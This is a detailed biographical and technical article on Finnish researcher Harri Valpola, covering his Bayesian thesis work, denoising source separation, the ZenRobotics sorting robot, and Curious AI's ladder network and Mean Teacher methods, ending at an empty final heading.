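# Harri Valpola: his career from Helsinki University of Technology to ZenRobotics, Curious AI and System 2 AI

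## Training and doctorate at Helsinki University of Technology, 1993–2003

Harri Valpola is a Finnish machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur. He received his doctorate from Helsinki University of Technology in 2000 and later co-founded ZenRobotics (2007), Curious AI (2015) and System 2 AI (2023). His early research was on neural networks, programs built from many simple connected units, in which a learning algorithm adjusts the strengths (weights) of the connections.

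The university, in Espoo just outside Helsinki, became part of Aalto University in 2010. Valpola worked in its Neural Networks Research Centre, headed by Teuvo Kohonen, which the Academy of Finland's *CoE Programme 1995–1999* lists as a national centre of excellence. In 1982, Kohonen (1934–2021) had introduced the self-organising map, an algorithm that groups similar observations and lays the groups out on a map, as Aalto University's *Speaking in Code* explains. Erkki Oja, a former student of Kohonen's, worked on principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most and describes each observation by its position along them. He directed the Finnish centre of excellence in neural networks from 2000 to 2005, according to Academia Europaea's *Erkki Oja*. The third professor, Juha Karhunen, wrote the 2001 textbook *Independent Component Analysis* with Oja and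 Aapo Hyvärinen, on separating mixed signals into statistically independent sources.

All of this is unsupervised learning, which means learning the structure of data that have no labels or correct answers. Oja (2002), in *Unsupervised learning in neural computation*, sorts the classical methods into two families. One extends principal component analysis and describes each observation by several numbers. The other, which includes Kohonen's map, assigns each observation to the prototype it most resembles.

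Valpola started with Kohonen's family of methods. He recalls in *Background of my research* that from June 1994 to May 1995 he ran simulations for Kohonen on a variant of the map that finds invariant features, which stay the same when an image shifts, rotates or changes size. His master's thesis, finished in May 1996, drew on both families. It was about sparse coding, which describes each sample with a small number of units out of a large pool. Good algorithms for this already existed, but they needed a lot of computation. Valpola developed one whose computation grew only in proportion to the number of inputs and the number of neurons.

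Valpola worked on his doctorate from 1996 to 2000. In the thesis's *Preface* (2000), he thanks Karhunen and Oja for supervising the work, and Kohonen for "guiding the early steps of my scientific career". He names no separate instructor. Some profiles call him Kohonen's student, which fits his early years better than the doctorate.

Valpola published as Harri Lappalainen until 2000, and a few papers from that year still carry the old name, according to the publication list on the *Former Workpage of Harri Valpola*. His doctoral thesis consists of an introduction and eight publications, five signed Lappalainen and three Valpola.

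### What the thesis set out to model

Valpola defended his thesis, *Bayesian Ensemble Learning for Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, on 10 November 2000. Factor analysis assumes that a few latent variables, which nobody observes directly and which the thesis calls factors, lie behind the many quantities that instruments record. For example, the spectrum of recorded speech has dozens of frequency bands, but a handful of numbers might describe the state of the vocal cords and vocal tract that produced it.

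The fullest account of the method is the fifth publication, Lappalainen and Honkela (2000), *Bayesian Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis by Multi-Layer Perceptrons*. At each time t the model is

x(t) = f(s(t)) + n(t)

where x is the vector of observations, s the vector of factors and n random noise. In ordinary factor analysis f is linear, so each observed channel is a weighted sum of the factors. Here f is a multi-layer perceptron, a standard neural network with one hidden layer:

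f(s) = B tanh(As + a) + b

The matrix A holds the weights from the factors to the hidden neurons, B holds those from the hidden neurons to the observations, and a and b are constant offsets. With enough hidden neurons, such a network can approximate any smooth mapping. The learning algorithm receives only x and must estimate the factors, the weights and the noise level of every channel together.

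Valpola (2000) writes in the thesis *Abstract* that earlier attempts at nonlinear models overfitted, and that in many of them the computation grew exponentially with the number of factors. The self-organising map, for example, covers the space of factors with a grid, so with ten grid points per factor, two factors need a hundred points and ten factors need ten billion. A perceptron needs only one more column of weights for each extra factor. The full learning algorithm in the thesis scales quadratically, which still allows far more factors than a grid does.

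### Why the best fit is a bad guide

Overfitting was the harder obstacle. Lappalainen and Honkela illustrate it with points scattered evenly inside a square. Two independent factors, one for each dimension, explain the points well. But a flexible enough network can also explain them with a single factor, by fitting one long winding curve through every point. The curve gives the points already seen a higher probability than the two factors do, but it makes the absurd prediction that every future point will fall on the curve.

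More data eventually solves this problem when a network learns from labelled examples, but not in unsupervised learning, because each new observation adds its own unknown factors.

The simplest fitting methods use a point estimate, the single best value for each unknown. Raiko (2001), in *Example Where Point Estimates Fail*, gives a small case in which this goes completely wrong. The data have three channels, and the model is linear with one factor. If the factor copies the first channel, s(t) = x₁(t), with weights of 1 for that channel and 0 for the other two, the first channel has no error. The noise level assumed for that channel, σ₁, can then shrink towards zero. Because the likelihood of the data contains the term 1/σ₁, it goes to infinity, even though the model shows nothing about how the three channels are related.

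Adding prior probabilities for the unknowns and looking for the most probable combination does not help much. The model multiplies weights by factors, so doubling a weight and halving the factors it multiplies leaves every prediction unchanged. Smaller factors have a higher probability density, and there are usually far more factor values than weights. The search therefore drives the weights up and the factors down, as Valpola (2000) explains in *Point estimates*, and ends on a very tall and very narrow peak. Such a peak holds little probability mass, which is what matters in Bayesian statistics.

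### Fitting a distribution instead

Bayesian inference keeps every possible explanation and weights each by its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data. Nobody can compute this posterior distribution exactly for a neural network. Valpola's thesis approximates it with a simpler distribution, q, in which every unknown (each factor at each moment, each weight, each noise level) has its own independent bell curve. Learning means adjusting the means and variances of these curves until q is as close as possible to the true posterior.

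Closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, which is zero only when they coincide. It cannot serve directly as the target, since it contains the intractable quantity p(x), the total probability of the data under the model. But p(x) does not depend on q. Valpola (2000), in *Cost function*, therefore subtracts its logarithm and minimises what remains. With θ standing for all the unknowns together:

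C = ∫ q(θ) ln [ q(θ) / p(x, θ) ] dθ = KL(q ‖ p(θ | x)) − ln p(x)

Everything in the integral can be computed, at least approximately. Because the divergence is never negative, C is never below −ln p(x). A low C is therefore evidence that the model itself suits the data, so C can also be used to choose the number of factors and hidden neurons.

One can also read C as the length in bits of a message that transmits the data through the factors, the weights and the leftover noise. In Raiko's example, suppose the first channel has a standard deviation of 1, the copying factor has a prior of the same width, and the assumed noise drops to 0.1. The channel now takes about 3.3 bits fewer per observation to describe, but q also has to specify the factor to a precision of about 0.1, which takes about 3.3 bits. If the noise drops to 0.01, both figures rise to about 6.6. The copying factor therefore no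 longer brings an infinite reward. It breaks even at best, and because its weights also take up bits, the model with the shortest message leaves it out. A factor that helps to explain several channels can shorten the message, because the message describes it once and saves bits on each channel.

The automatic pruning works the same way. If a factor adds more to the quantity being minimised than it removes, the algorithm lets the factor's distribution in q widen until it matches the prior, where it adds nothing, and the weights leading out of the factor shrink towards zero. The user therefore doesn't have to choose the number of factors beforehand.

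A drawback of pruning is that the algorithm may discard every factor at the start of learning, when the weights are random and no factor is useful yet. Raiko (2001), in *Pruning*, notes that a neuron lost this way does not come back. Lappalainen and Honkela guarded against this by setting the factors' initial values with linear principal component analysis and holding them fixed for the first 50 of the 7,500 passes through the data in a full run.

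Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had published the method in 1993 and David MacKay had developed it further in 1995, mostly for supervised problems. Other groups were applying it to linear unsupervised models at about the same time. Valpola extended it to nonlinear unsupervised models, where the difficulty is passing whole distributions through a neural network instead of single numbers. His first attempt used an approximation that was too crude, according to Valpola (2000), in *Contents of the publications and author's contributions*. The version in the fifth publication tracks how each factor influences each output along every path through the network. With N factors, a forward pass takes about 5N times as much computation as an ordinary one.

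"Ensemble learning" now usually means combining the predictions of several models, and Valpola called the method variational Bayesian learning in his later papers.

### Tests on artificial data and on a pulp process

Lappalainen and Honkela first tested the algorithm on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They generated ten channels of data by passing five factors through a random network, then let the algorithm find the number of factors. Given ten factors, it used five. Given seven factors and 100 hidden neurons, it again used five factors but dropped only six or seven neurons. The message-length interpretation explains the difference, because a superfluous factor adds 1,000 values to the message, one per observation, whereas a superfluous neuron adds about 25 weights.

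A harder test used eight factors whose distributions were not bell curves, observed through 20 channels. This time the algorithm was given the number of factors. Linear independent component analysis recovered them with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7 decibels, meaning the signal was barely stronger than the noise. The nonlinear method reached 13.2 decibels after 2,000 passes, and 17.3 after a further 5,500 passes with a more flexible model of the factors.

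The main real-world test used 30 sensor signals from an industrial pulp process, each 2,480 measurements long. An expert had first roughly aligned the signals to allow for the time the pulp takes to flow through the plant. Ten nonlinear factors explained as much of the variation as 21 linear ones, and the cost function was lowest for a network with ten factors and 30 hidden neurons.

The nonlinear model reduces the total complexity rather than just moving it from the factors into the network. A network of that size has 1,260 weights and offsets, 600 more than the 660 in a linear model with 21 factors. But the nonlinear model uses 11 fewer factors, which removes 27,280 values over 2,480 moments.

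The result is still narrow. It measures how well each model reproduces the data it learned from, not how well it predicts, and the only other model compared was linear factor analysis. The model also did not use the order of the measurements, so shuffling them would have given the same factors. Lappalainen and Honkela thought the factors might correspond to physical states of the process but left that for further study. Valpola (2000), in *Results*, claims the advantage "at least for that data set".

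In *Nonlinear Blind Source Separation by Variational Bayesian Learning*, Valpola, Oja and colleagues also applied the nonlinear model to speech, using 2,547 spectra from 24 Finnish words spoken by 20 people. The model again needed fewer factors for the same accuracy, most clearly when the number of factors was small.

Lappalainen and Honkela considered their least realistic approximation to be the assumption that all the unknowns are independent given the data, because a change in one weight can often make up for a change in another. They also acknowledged that their treatment of the hidden neurons was accurate only for small variances and could otherwise produce a negative variance, which is meaningless. In *Unsupervised Variational Bayesian Learning of Nonlinear Models*, Honkela and Valpola later replaced that treatment with one that stays accurate for large variances.

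### Co-authors, and a year in Zurich

Antti Honkela helped run the simulations for the fifth publication and became one of Valpola's most frequent co-authors. Valpola was also the instructor of Honkela's master's thesis, *Nonlinear Switching State-Space Models*, with Karhunen as supervisor. From 2001, Tapani Raiko worked with Valpola on data with missing values and on building larger models from standard blocks. Alexander Ilin, with Valpola and Oja, used the method to detect when an industrial process changes its behaviour. Raiko and Ilin later became Valpola's business partners.

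Ilin's work depended on an extension that repaired the model's blindness to time. Valpola and Karhunen (2002), in *An Unsupervised Ensemble Learning Method for Nonlinear Dynamic State-Space Models*, added a second neural network, g, which predicts the factors at each moment from those just before:

s(t) = g(s(t − 1)) + m(t)

where m is again noise. On artificial data from a chaotic process the extended model recovered the hidden dynamics and clearly outperformed the nonlinear prediction methods then available. It was also slow, and Valpola and Karhunen themselves call it computationally demanding.

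In 2003 Valpola did postdoctoral research at the University of Zurich, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Harri Valpola*. The university's AI Lab published his technical report *Behaviourally meaningful representations from normalisation and context-guided denoising* the following year. Denoising means recovering a clean signal from a corrupted one.

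## Research fellowship and ZenRobotics, 2004–2014

Valpola worked in Zurich from September 2003 on ADAPT, a robotics project in which he designed the robot's neural control architecture, mostly for perception. He recalls in his annotated publication list that by then he had come to doubt the Bayesian methods of his thesis. They were slow and unreliable, and his dynamic model took weeks to learn even ten factors. He had also tried to split such models into modules that run separately and exchange messages with delays, which he calls a nightmare. The areas of the cerebral cortex appear to work this way, so he concluded that the methods lacked something important.

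On 1 November 2004 Valpola returned to Helsinki University of Technology, this time to the Laboratory of Computational Engineering. He gives 30 November 2010 as his last day there. The Lifeboat Foundation lists him as an Academy Research Fellow for this period, a post that the Academy of Finland funds. Valpola writes in *Harri Valpola* that he led a computational neuroscience group from 2005 to 2010 and taught a course called Information Processing in the Brain from 2009 to 2011.

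### Denoising source separation

Denoising source separation, the method that took over from the Bayesian models, began as a seminar exercise in about January 1997. Valpola had to separate mixed signals with FastICA, a fast algorithm for independent component analysis that uses only the distribution of the signals' values and ignores their order in time. He noticed that one of its steps amounts to denoising. One of the artificial signals repeated exactly every 23 time steps, so he tried a denoising step that used the repetition, and the algorithm reached an apparently perfect solution in two rounds. Valpola writes that the method seemed "too weird and simple" and that he was busy with his thesis. He published a first version with Petteri Pajunen in 2000. The full account is Särelä and Valpola (2005), *Denoising Source Separation*. Jaakko Särelä had been using the method on recordings of the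 brain's magnetic field.

Each sensor in such a recording picks up a different mixture of the same underlying signals, or sources:

X = AS + ν

Here X holds the recordings, one row per sensor, S holds the sources, A the mixing weights and ν the noise. The task is to find a list of weights, w, such that the weighted sum of the sensors gives back one source. The data first go through a step called sphering, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. The algorithm then starts from arbitrary weights and repeats four steps:

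1. Estimate the source with the current weights: s = wᵀX.
2. Denoise the estimate: s⁺ = f(s).
3. Re-estimate the weights by correlating each row of X with the cleaned signal: w⁺ = Xs⁺ᵀ.
4. Scale the weights back to length one: w = w⁺ / ‖w⁺‖.

If the first estimate mixes the source that repeats every 23 steps with several others, a denoising function that averages over successive periods keeps the repeating part and weakens the rest. The cleaned signal then correlates more strongly with the repeating source than the first estimate did. The new weights therefore shift towards that source, and the next estimate contains more of it.

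When the denoising function f is a fixed linear filter, Särelä and Valpola show that the loop is equivalent to principal component analysis of the filtered data. Sphering has made all directions equally variable, so without the filter there would be no principal direction to find. A filter that passes slow changes leaves more of a slow source than of a fast one, and the slow source's direction now has the most variance. If the weights contain two sources in the ratio c₁/c₂, after n rounds the ratio is

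(c₁/c₂) · (λ₁/λ₂)ⁿ

where λ measures how much of each source survives the filter. With values of 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio triples every round and has grown about 59,000-fold after ten. If the two values are equal, the ratio never changes, and no number of rounds will separate the sources.

The user must therefore know something that sets the wanted signal apart. Särelä and Valpola see this as a strength, since experimenters nearly always know something about their signals and can easily use that knowledge in a denoising procedure. They tested versions of the method on artificial mixtures, real brain recordings and a simulated mobile phone network, where engineers design the transmitted signals themselves.

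With Alexander Ilin and Erkki Oja, Valpola also applied the method to climate data. They looked for the component that varied most from year to year and found El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. Climate scientists already knew about El Niño, so the result was more a check on the method than a discovery. Valpola points out that the linear version found the set of directions that contained the interesting signals but could not tell the individual signals apart. Ilin and Valpola then separated them by their frequencies.

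### Building brains for robots

Valpola was mainly interested in denoising as a model of the brain. In many hierarchical learning models, higher areas send predictions down to lower areas, which send back the errors. The downward signals must subtract the predicted part, so they should be inhibitory, but long-range connections in the cortex are excitatory. In Zurich it occurred to Valpola that these connections looked more like denoising, with the higher area supporting whatever fits the context. He set out the theory in a 2005 conference paper with "a hypothesis" in its title.

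According to the slides of a keynote talk by Valpola (2008), *From Raw Data to Abstract Concepts*, the research group's purpose was to find out how the brain works by "building brains for robots". The talk starts with a problem in Bayesian decision theory, which prescribes working out the probability of every state of the world and every outcome of every action. Brains and computers lack the resources for that, so they have to select what to consider. But selecting is itself a decision, which seems to require another selection, and so on endlessly.

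Valpola proposed to solve this by letting each area of the cortex make its own selection. In his model, an area's input determines the activity of its neurons, and signals from other areas then strengthen or weaken that activity according to context. The neurons compete, and the winners adjust their connections towards the input that activated them. Attention is the selection at each moment, and learning is the same kind of selection over a longer time. Antti Yli-Krekola implemented the model in his master's thesis.

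In simulations the model learned to recognise categories of objects without labels, although the objects never appeared in isolation. It could also switch its attention from one object to another. The talk shows only a few samples and does not compare the model with other methods. It also describes a mechanism for learning how relations depend on context, but gives no details beyond the remark that it "seems to work fine in simulations".

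The group's work on movement was closer to a usable robot. It modelled the cerebellum, the brain region that coordinates movement. *Cerebellar Control for Coordination*, a 2007 workshop poster by Lukka and Valpola, describes the learning rule. A simple built-in reflex corrects a disturbance after it happens. The controller keeps a fading memory of recent sensor inputs, and whenever the reflex fires, the controller links the correction to the inputs that came just before. The next time similar inputs arrive, the controller makes the correction in advance.

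They tested this on a simulated arm with three flexible joints and a delay in its sensors. Each reflex responds only to its own joint, but pushing one joint also moves the others, so the reflexes alone would have made the arm vibrate. The controller learned to allow for these effects between joints and kept the arm steady. Other members of the group tried the model on a load-carrying robot and combined it with a model of trial-and-error learning.

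### The founding of ZenRobotics

The poster lists Tuomas Lukka under both Valpola's research group and a company called Zendroid, which later became ZenRobotics. Valpola, Lukka and Jufo Peltomaa founded the company in 2007. Lukka had earned a doctorate in physical chemistry at 20 and spent three years at Harvard. He then worked at Hybrid Graphics, a Finnish software company that Peltomaa had co-founded and that the chip maker NVIDIA later bought, according to AWE's *Jufo Peltomaa*.

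Valpola writes that ZenRobotics commercialised the results of his research group. The group supplied two of the founders and a general approach to controlling robots, but by Lukka's account, potential customers determined the product. In a 2011 interview with Prodigious, *Tuomas Lukka*, he sums up the first business plan as "do something really cool in robotics". The founders called several hundred Finnish companies and visited many of them to find out what someone would pay for, which led them to recycling.

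Sources disagree about Valpola's position at ZenRobotics. The Lifeboat Foundation says he became chief executive in 2007, while other profiles list him as principal scientist and his own web pages list him only as a co-founder. Lukka was chief scientist in 2011. Timo Taalas was chief executive by 2014 and, according to Zonebourse's *Timo Taalas*, held the post until 2019. That business-data page is not very reliable, since it gives two founding years for the company. Valpola was most likely the first chief executive and later moved to a research post, but the date of the change is uncertain.

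Valpola was also managing director of Enespa, an energy-saving company, from 1999 to 2014, according to the Lifeboat Foundation.

### How the waste-sorting robot works

Factory robots usually handle known objects in known positions, but construction waste arrives as a heap of broken pieces that vary in shape, size and weight. In *Method for the selection of physical objects in a robot system*, a patent first filed in Finland in June 2010, Valpola and Lukka (2015) explain that pieces in such a heap hide one another, which makes them hard to recognise and locate, and that neighbouring pieces get in the gripper's way. Even after recognising a piece correctly, the robot may pick up another lying on top of it, or two that are stuck together. Each such mistake puts the wrong material into the sorted pile, which recyclers need to be as pure as possible.

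The usual approach was to recognise an object first and then pick it up. The patent allows the robot to do these steps in the opposite order:

1. A camera views the working area, and the program chooses a position and angle for the gripper. It does not yet need to know what the object is.
2. The arm moves to the target. The camera can check where the gripper actually is, and the program corrects the movement until the error is small enough. From these checks it also learns how the arm's coordinates correspond to the camera's.
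3. Force sensors detect whether the movement has failed, for example because something is blocking the gripper.
4. The camera checks whether the gripper is holding an object.
5. The arm can then carry the object to a place with a constant background and nothing else in view, where other sensors determine its type.
6. The arm moves to a set position and releases the object.

The program stores the camera data and the outcome of every attempt. It uses these records to predict how likely a new grip is to succeed, and chooses the next grip based on those predictions. The robot produces its own labelled examples, so nobody has to mark in advance which pieces are easy to grip.

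An object is also easier to recognize once it is moving with the gripper. A second patent by Valpola, which goes back to a Finnish application of October 2010, uses several images taken during the movement (European Patent Office, *Method for the filtering of target object images in a robot system*, 2019). The program computes the differences between the images to make a mask that separates the gripped object from its surroundings. It then classifies only the part of the image that belongs to the object (abstract in Patenton, *Method of filtering images of target object in robotics system*, 2016).

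The first patent's claims cover cameras, force sensors and a record of past grips, but not the cortical model. However, according to TREA's *Harri Valpola*, ZenRobotics also obtained a separate patent by Valpola, *Method for selecting information*, granted in 2012. The patent's title matches the central theme of his work on the cortex.

The machine a company sells may differ from the designs in its patents. Climate-KIC, a European climate innovation body, says the commercial robot works in the conventional order, with software recognising the wanted materials before the arms pick them out. It reports 2,000 picks an hour per gripper on construction and demolition waste, and 98 per cent purity in the sorted material. Purity does not measure how much of the wanted material the robot missed.

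The robot could lift objects weighing up to 20 kilograms and measuring up to 1.5 by 0.5 metres from an area of 2 by 1.6 metres, according to Recycling Product News' *ZenRobotics Recycler*. A later model averaged 3,000 picks an hour, Taalas said in Construction & Demolition Recycling's *ZenRobotics introduces sorting system*.

The company installed its first robot in Helsinki and expanded into China and the United States in 2016, according to Plant Machinery Vehicles' *Terex MP acquires robotic waste recycling company ZenRobotics*. In August 2022 the American machinery maker Terex announced that it had bought ZenRobotics' assets and would keep the name as one of its brands (Terex, 2022).

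### The 2012 paper and the return to research

Valpola kept a university affiliation while he worked at the company. In January 2011 he noted on his old web page that he was back in his former department. His main publication of the next few years, *Deep Learning Made Easier by Linear Transformations in Perceptrons* (2012), came from there. He wrote it with Tapani Raiko, its first author, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning at New York University. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which were then difficult to train.

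The paper separates the linear part of what a network learns from the nonlinear part. It adds shortcut connections, C, that run from the input x straight to the output y, past the hidden neurons:

y = W₂ f(W₁x) + Cx

It also changes the hidden neurons so that, averaged over the data, both their output and their slope are zero. For a neuron that computes tanh(u), this means using

f(u) = tanh(u) + αu + β

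with α and β set to make the two averages vanish. When the neuron's inputs are close to zero, for example, tanh(u) is almost the straight line u. In that case α is close to −1, the line cancels out, and only the slight curvature remains. The shortcuts take over the linear part.

This makes learning easier because ordinary gradient descent adjusts each weight as if the others stayed fixed. When two weights have overlapping effects, their adjustments interfere. The natural gradient method corrects for this with the Fisher information matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Raiko and colleagues show that their transformations bring this matrix closer to a diagonal one, in which the overlaps are zero. The ordinary gradient then comes closer to the natural gradient, with no need to compute the matrix. A follow-up paper,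 *Pushing Stochastic Gradient towards Second-Order Methods* (Vatanen, Raiko and colleagues, 2013), added a third transformation, which puts the neurons' outputs on a common scale.

The shortcuts had a precedent in Valpola's Bayesian work. One of the models in Honkela, Valpola and colleagues (2007), *Blind Separation of Nonlinear Mixtures by Variational Bayesian Learning*, had a linear path around its hidden layer, because nearly linear mappings would otherwise have been hard to represent.

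Apart from these two papers, Valpola published little between 2010 and late 2014. He attributes this in *Research of Harri Valpola* to his concentrating on "applying machine learning in the real world" after founding ZenRobotics. He continued to publish at first, and his publication list includes conference papers from 2008, 2009 and 2010, when he still had his fellowship and research group. In 2014, he writes, the product was "pretty much ready" and he could go back to research. He resumed work on unsupervised learning and denoising, this time in deep networks, which led to the ladder network.

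## Curious AI and learning from few labels, 2014–2021

Valpola first described the ladder network in November 2014, in the book chapter *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning*. In 2015 he co-founded The Curious AI Company in Helsinki. Tapani Raiko's Aalto University profile lists Raiko as a co-founder too. Antti Rasmus and Mathias Berglund worked there from the first year, but it is unclear whether they were founders. The company kept close ties with Aalto. For example, Tomi Peltola was both a postdoctoral researcher at Aalto and a research scientist at Curious AI, according to the university's *Designing AI that understands humans' goals better* (2019).

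Most machine learning at the time depended on large sets of examples labelled by hand, and labelling them was slow and expensive. Curious AI worked mainly on semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Valpola called existing AI "a stupid lizard brain" because it needed so much data, and said he wanted to build something closer to a mammal's brain.

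Lifeline Ventures, Invus and the venture capital firm Balderton invested the first €800,000 in Curious AI, which Balderton announced in its *Investment Update* in October 2015. A second round in September 2017 raised $3.675 million. The AI investor Court Westcott led it and became the company's chairman, according to Balderton's *The Curious AI Company raises $3.675m to continue pioneering AI research*. The other new investors were Data Collective (DCVC), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Tekes, the Finnish funding agency for innovation. ONE's start-up database entry, *The Curious AI Company*, also lists a €1.2 million convertible loan and gives a total of €5.3 million, but the investors' announcements do not mention the loan.

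### How the ladder network works

The ladder network builds on the denoising autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. An encoder turns a corrupted input into an internal representation, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the clean input from it. This training needs no labels, but it suits classification poorly because the representation has to keep details that a classifier should ignore. For the decoder to reproduce a handwritten digit exactly, for example, the top of the encoder has to preserve the slant and thickness of every stroke.

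Valpola's solution was to add sideways connections from each layer of the encoder to the decoder layer at the same level. Details can then reach the decoder without passing through the top, which leaves the upper layers free to represent more abstract features. Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*, combined this design with ordinary supervised learning. Each training step works as follows:

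1. The encoder processes the image without noise and stores the values at each layer, zₗ.
2. The same encoder, with the same weights, processes the image again. This time the program adds random noise to the input and to every layer, which gives the noisy values z̃ₗ.
3. The decoder works from the top layer down. At each layer it combines the noisy values with its result from the layer above to estimate the clean values. The estimate is ẑₗ.
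4. The denoising cost measures how far each estimate is from the clean values of step 1.
5. If the image has a label, t, the supervised cost measures how little probability the noisy encoder's output, ỹ, gave to the correct answer.

Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the sum of the two costs:

C = −ln P(ỹ = t | x) + Σₗ λₗ ‖zₗ − ẑₗ‖²

The multipliers λₗ set the importance of each layer. The first term applies only to labelled images. After training, the classifier uses only the encoder, without noise.

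In step 3, the decoder estimates each neuron's clean value as a weighted average:

ẑ = v z̃ + (1 − v) μ

where μ is the value that the layer above predicts. If both the noise and the uncertainty of the prediction follow bell curves, the best weight is v = σ_z² / (σ_z² + σ_n²), where σ_z² is the variance that remains after the prediction and σ_n² is the variance of the noise. Most of the experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a variance of 0.09. If the layer above predicts a neuron poorly and leaves a variance of 1, v is 0.92 and the decoder mostly keeps the noisy value. If the prediction is good and leaves a variance of only 0.01, v falls to 0.1 and the prediction dominates. The network learns how μ and v should depend on the layer above.

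The denoising loss also trains the encoder to learn features that the rest of the network can predict. Denoising source separation worked the same way. Both methods must keep the signal from becoming constant, because a constant signal is the easiest to denoise. Rasmus and colleagues do this by rescaling every neuron's values to a fixed variance.

### Results on digits and photographs

The main test was a version of MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, in which the network was not allowed to use the positions of the pixels. The table shows the percentage of test images each method misclassified.

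| Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | All 60,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same encoder, no denoising cost | 21.74 | 5.70 | 0.80 |
| Virtual adversarial training, the best earlier method | 2.12 | 1.32 | 0.64 |
| Denoising cost at the top layer only | 3.06 | 1.53 | 0.78 |
| Denoising cost at the input only | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Full ladder network | 1.06 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

With ten labelled examples of each digit, the ladder network misclassified about 1% of images, while the same encoder without the denoising loss misclassified more than 20%. Koskenlaakso (2018) is probably referring to this result in *Curious Finnish startup researches third wave of AI*, which describes learning digits "from just ten examples".

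Besides the 100 labels in the headline figure, Rasmus and colleagues used 10,000 more labelled images to choose the noise level and the multipliers. Someone with only 100 labels could not do this. They acknowledge using the extra labels and say this was customary in the field. They also warn that MNIST is so easy that 100 labels are far more useful there than in many other datasets.

CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and cars, was harder. Rasmus and colleagues tried only the version with a denoising cost at the top layer, which they call the Γ-model. With 4,000 labels, its error rate was 20.40 per cent, compared with 31.9 per cent for the best earlier result they cite. Most of the improvement came from a better network, which reached 23.33 per cent without any unlabelled images, and the denoising cost accounted for the remaining drop of about three points.

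### Which parts mattered

The ladder network had many parts, and its success alone did not show which were necessary. In *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture*, Pezeshki, Fan and colleagues (2016) tested this on MNIST by removing or replacing one part at a time and retuning the settings for each variant. Their group, which included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, was independent of Curious AI. With 100 labels, their copy of the full network had an error rate of 1.09 per cent, close to the original result.

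The sideways connections mattered most. A reduced version with noise and a denoising cost only at the input had an error rate of 1.86 per cent, which rose to 16.39 per cent without the sideways connections. When Pezeshki and colleagues made the decoder combine its two inputs with a simple weighted sum, the error rate rose to 5.03 per cent, mostly because the decoder could no longer multiply them.

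With all 60,000 labels, by contrast, adding noise alone cut an ordinary network's error rate from 1.18 to 0.82 per cent, and the rest of the ladder lowered it only to 0.61 per cent.

It is less clear whether the upper layers also need denoising costs. Pezeshki and colleagues found that using a denoising cost only at the input raised the error rate from 1.09 to 1.69 per cent with 100 labels. The difference was negligible in the original experiments, where the best settings for 100 labels gave the input cost a multiplier of 1,000 and most of the other layers 0.1. The two groups used different functions to combine the signals, which may explain the disagreement.

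### Mean Teacher

Valpola's next method, Mean Teacher, grew out of the Γ-model but had no decoder. In the Γ-model, the network's answer for the clean image serves as the target for its answer for the noisy version, so the network is both teacher and student. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) warn that this can cause confirmation bias, where the network misclassifies an unlabelled image and then trains on its own mistake, making the mistake harder to correct.

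One remedy is to average several predictions, because the average tends to be more accurate than any single prediction. Samuli Laine and Timo Aila had done this in 2016 with Temporal Ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image. But it updates each average only once per pass through the data, so with a very large dataset the training targets are always out of date.

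Tarvainen and Valpola averaged the network's weights instead. After every training step t, the program updates the teacher's weights, θ′, from the student's weights, θ:

θ′ₜ = α θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

The teacher and the student then each process the same image with different random noise, η′ and η. The consistency cost is the average squared difference between their answers:

J(θ) = E ‖f(x, θ′, η′) − f(x, θ, η)‖²

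Training changes only the student, to reduce this cost and, on labelled images, the ordinary classification cost. The teacher changes only through the averaging.

Suppose α is 0.99 and one of the student's weights keeps jumping between 0.4 and 0.6. The teacher's copy settles within 0.001 of 0.5, so the fluctuation almost disappears. If the student's weight instead moves from 0 to 1 and stays there, the teacher's copy reaches 0.01 after one step and 0.63 after a hundred. With α at 0.999, it takes a thousand steps to reach 0.63. In their tests on photographs of house numbers, Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 early in training, when the student improves quickly and its old weights soon go out of date, and 0.999 later.

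They compared Mean Teacher with the same network acting as its own teacher, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, the set of house-number images. The figures are again percentages of misclassified test images.

| Dataset and number of labels | Labels only | Network as its own teacher | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 250 | 27.77 | 9.69 | 4.35 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 12.32 | 4.95 | 3.95 |
| SVHN, all 73,257 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
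| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 46.43 | 27.36 | 21.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 20.66 | 13.20 | 12.31 |
| CIFAR-10, all 50,000 | 5.82 | 6.06 | 5.94 |

The averaging helped most when the fewest images had labels and made almost no difference when all of them did. Adding unlabelled images also helped. With 500 labels on SVHN, an extra 500,000 unlabelled images of house numbers cut the error rate from 4.18 to 2.46 per cent, slightly lower than the network's error rate with all 73,257 labels.

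Mean Teacher's advantage was less clear on CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labels, Temporal Ensembling did about as well, with an error rate of 12.16 per cent, and a newer version of virtual adversarial training did better, at 10.55 per cent. Mean Teacher also depended on randomly shifting and flipping the training images. Without that, its error rate was 17.74 per cent, slightly worse than the 17.08 per cent achieved when the network acted as its own teacher.

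Tarvainen and Valpola's best-known results come from larger networks. A 26-layer network brought the CIFAR-10 error rate down to 6.28 per cent. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, a 152-layer network with labels for a tenth of the images had an error rate of 9.11 per cent, compared with the previous best of 35.24. An ImageNet answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's first five guesses. It is hard to tell how much of the ImageNet gain is due to Mean Teacher, because the comparison does not include the same network trained only on the labelled images.

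### What later methods kept

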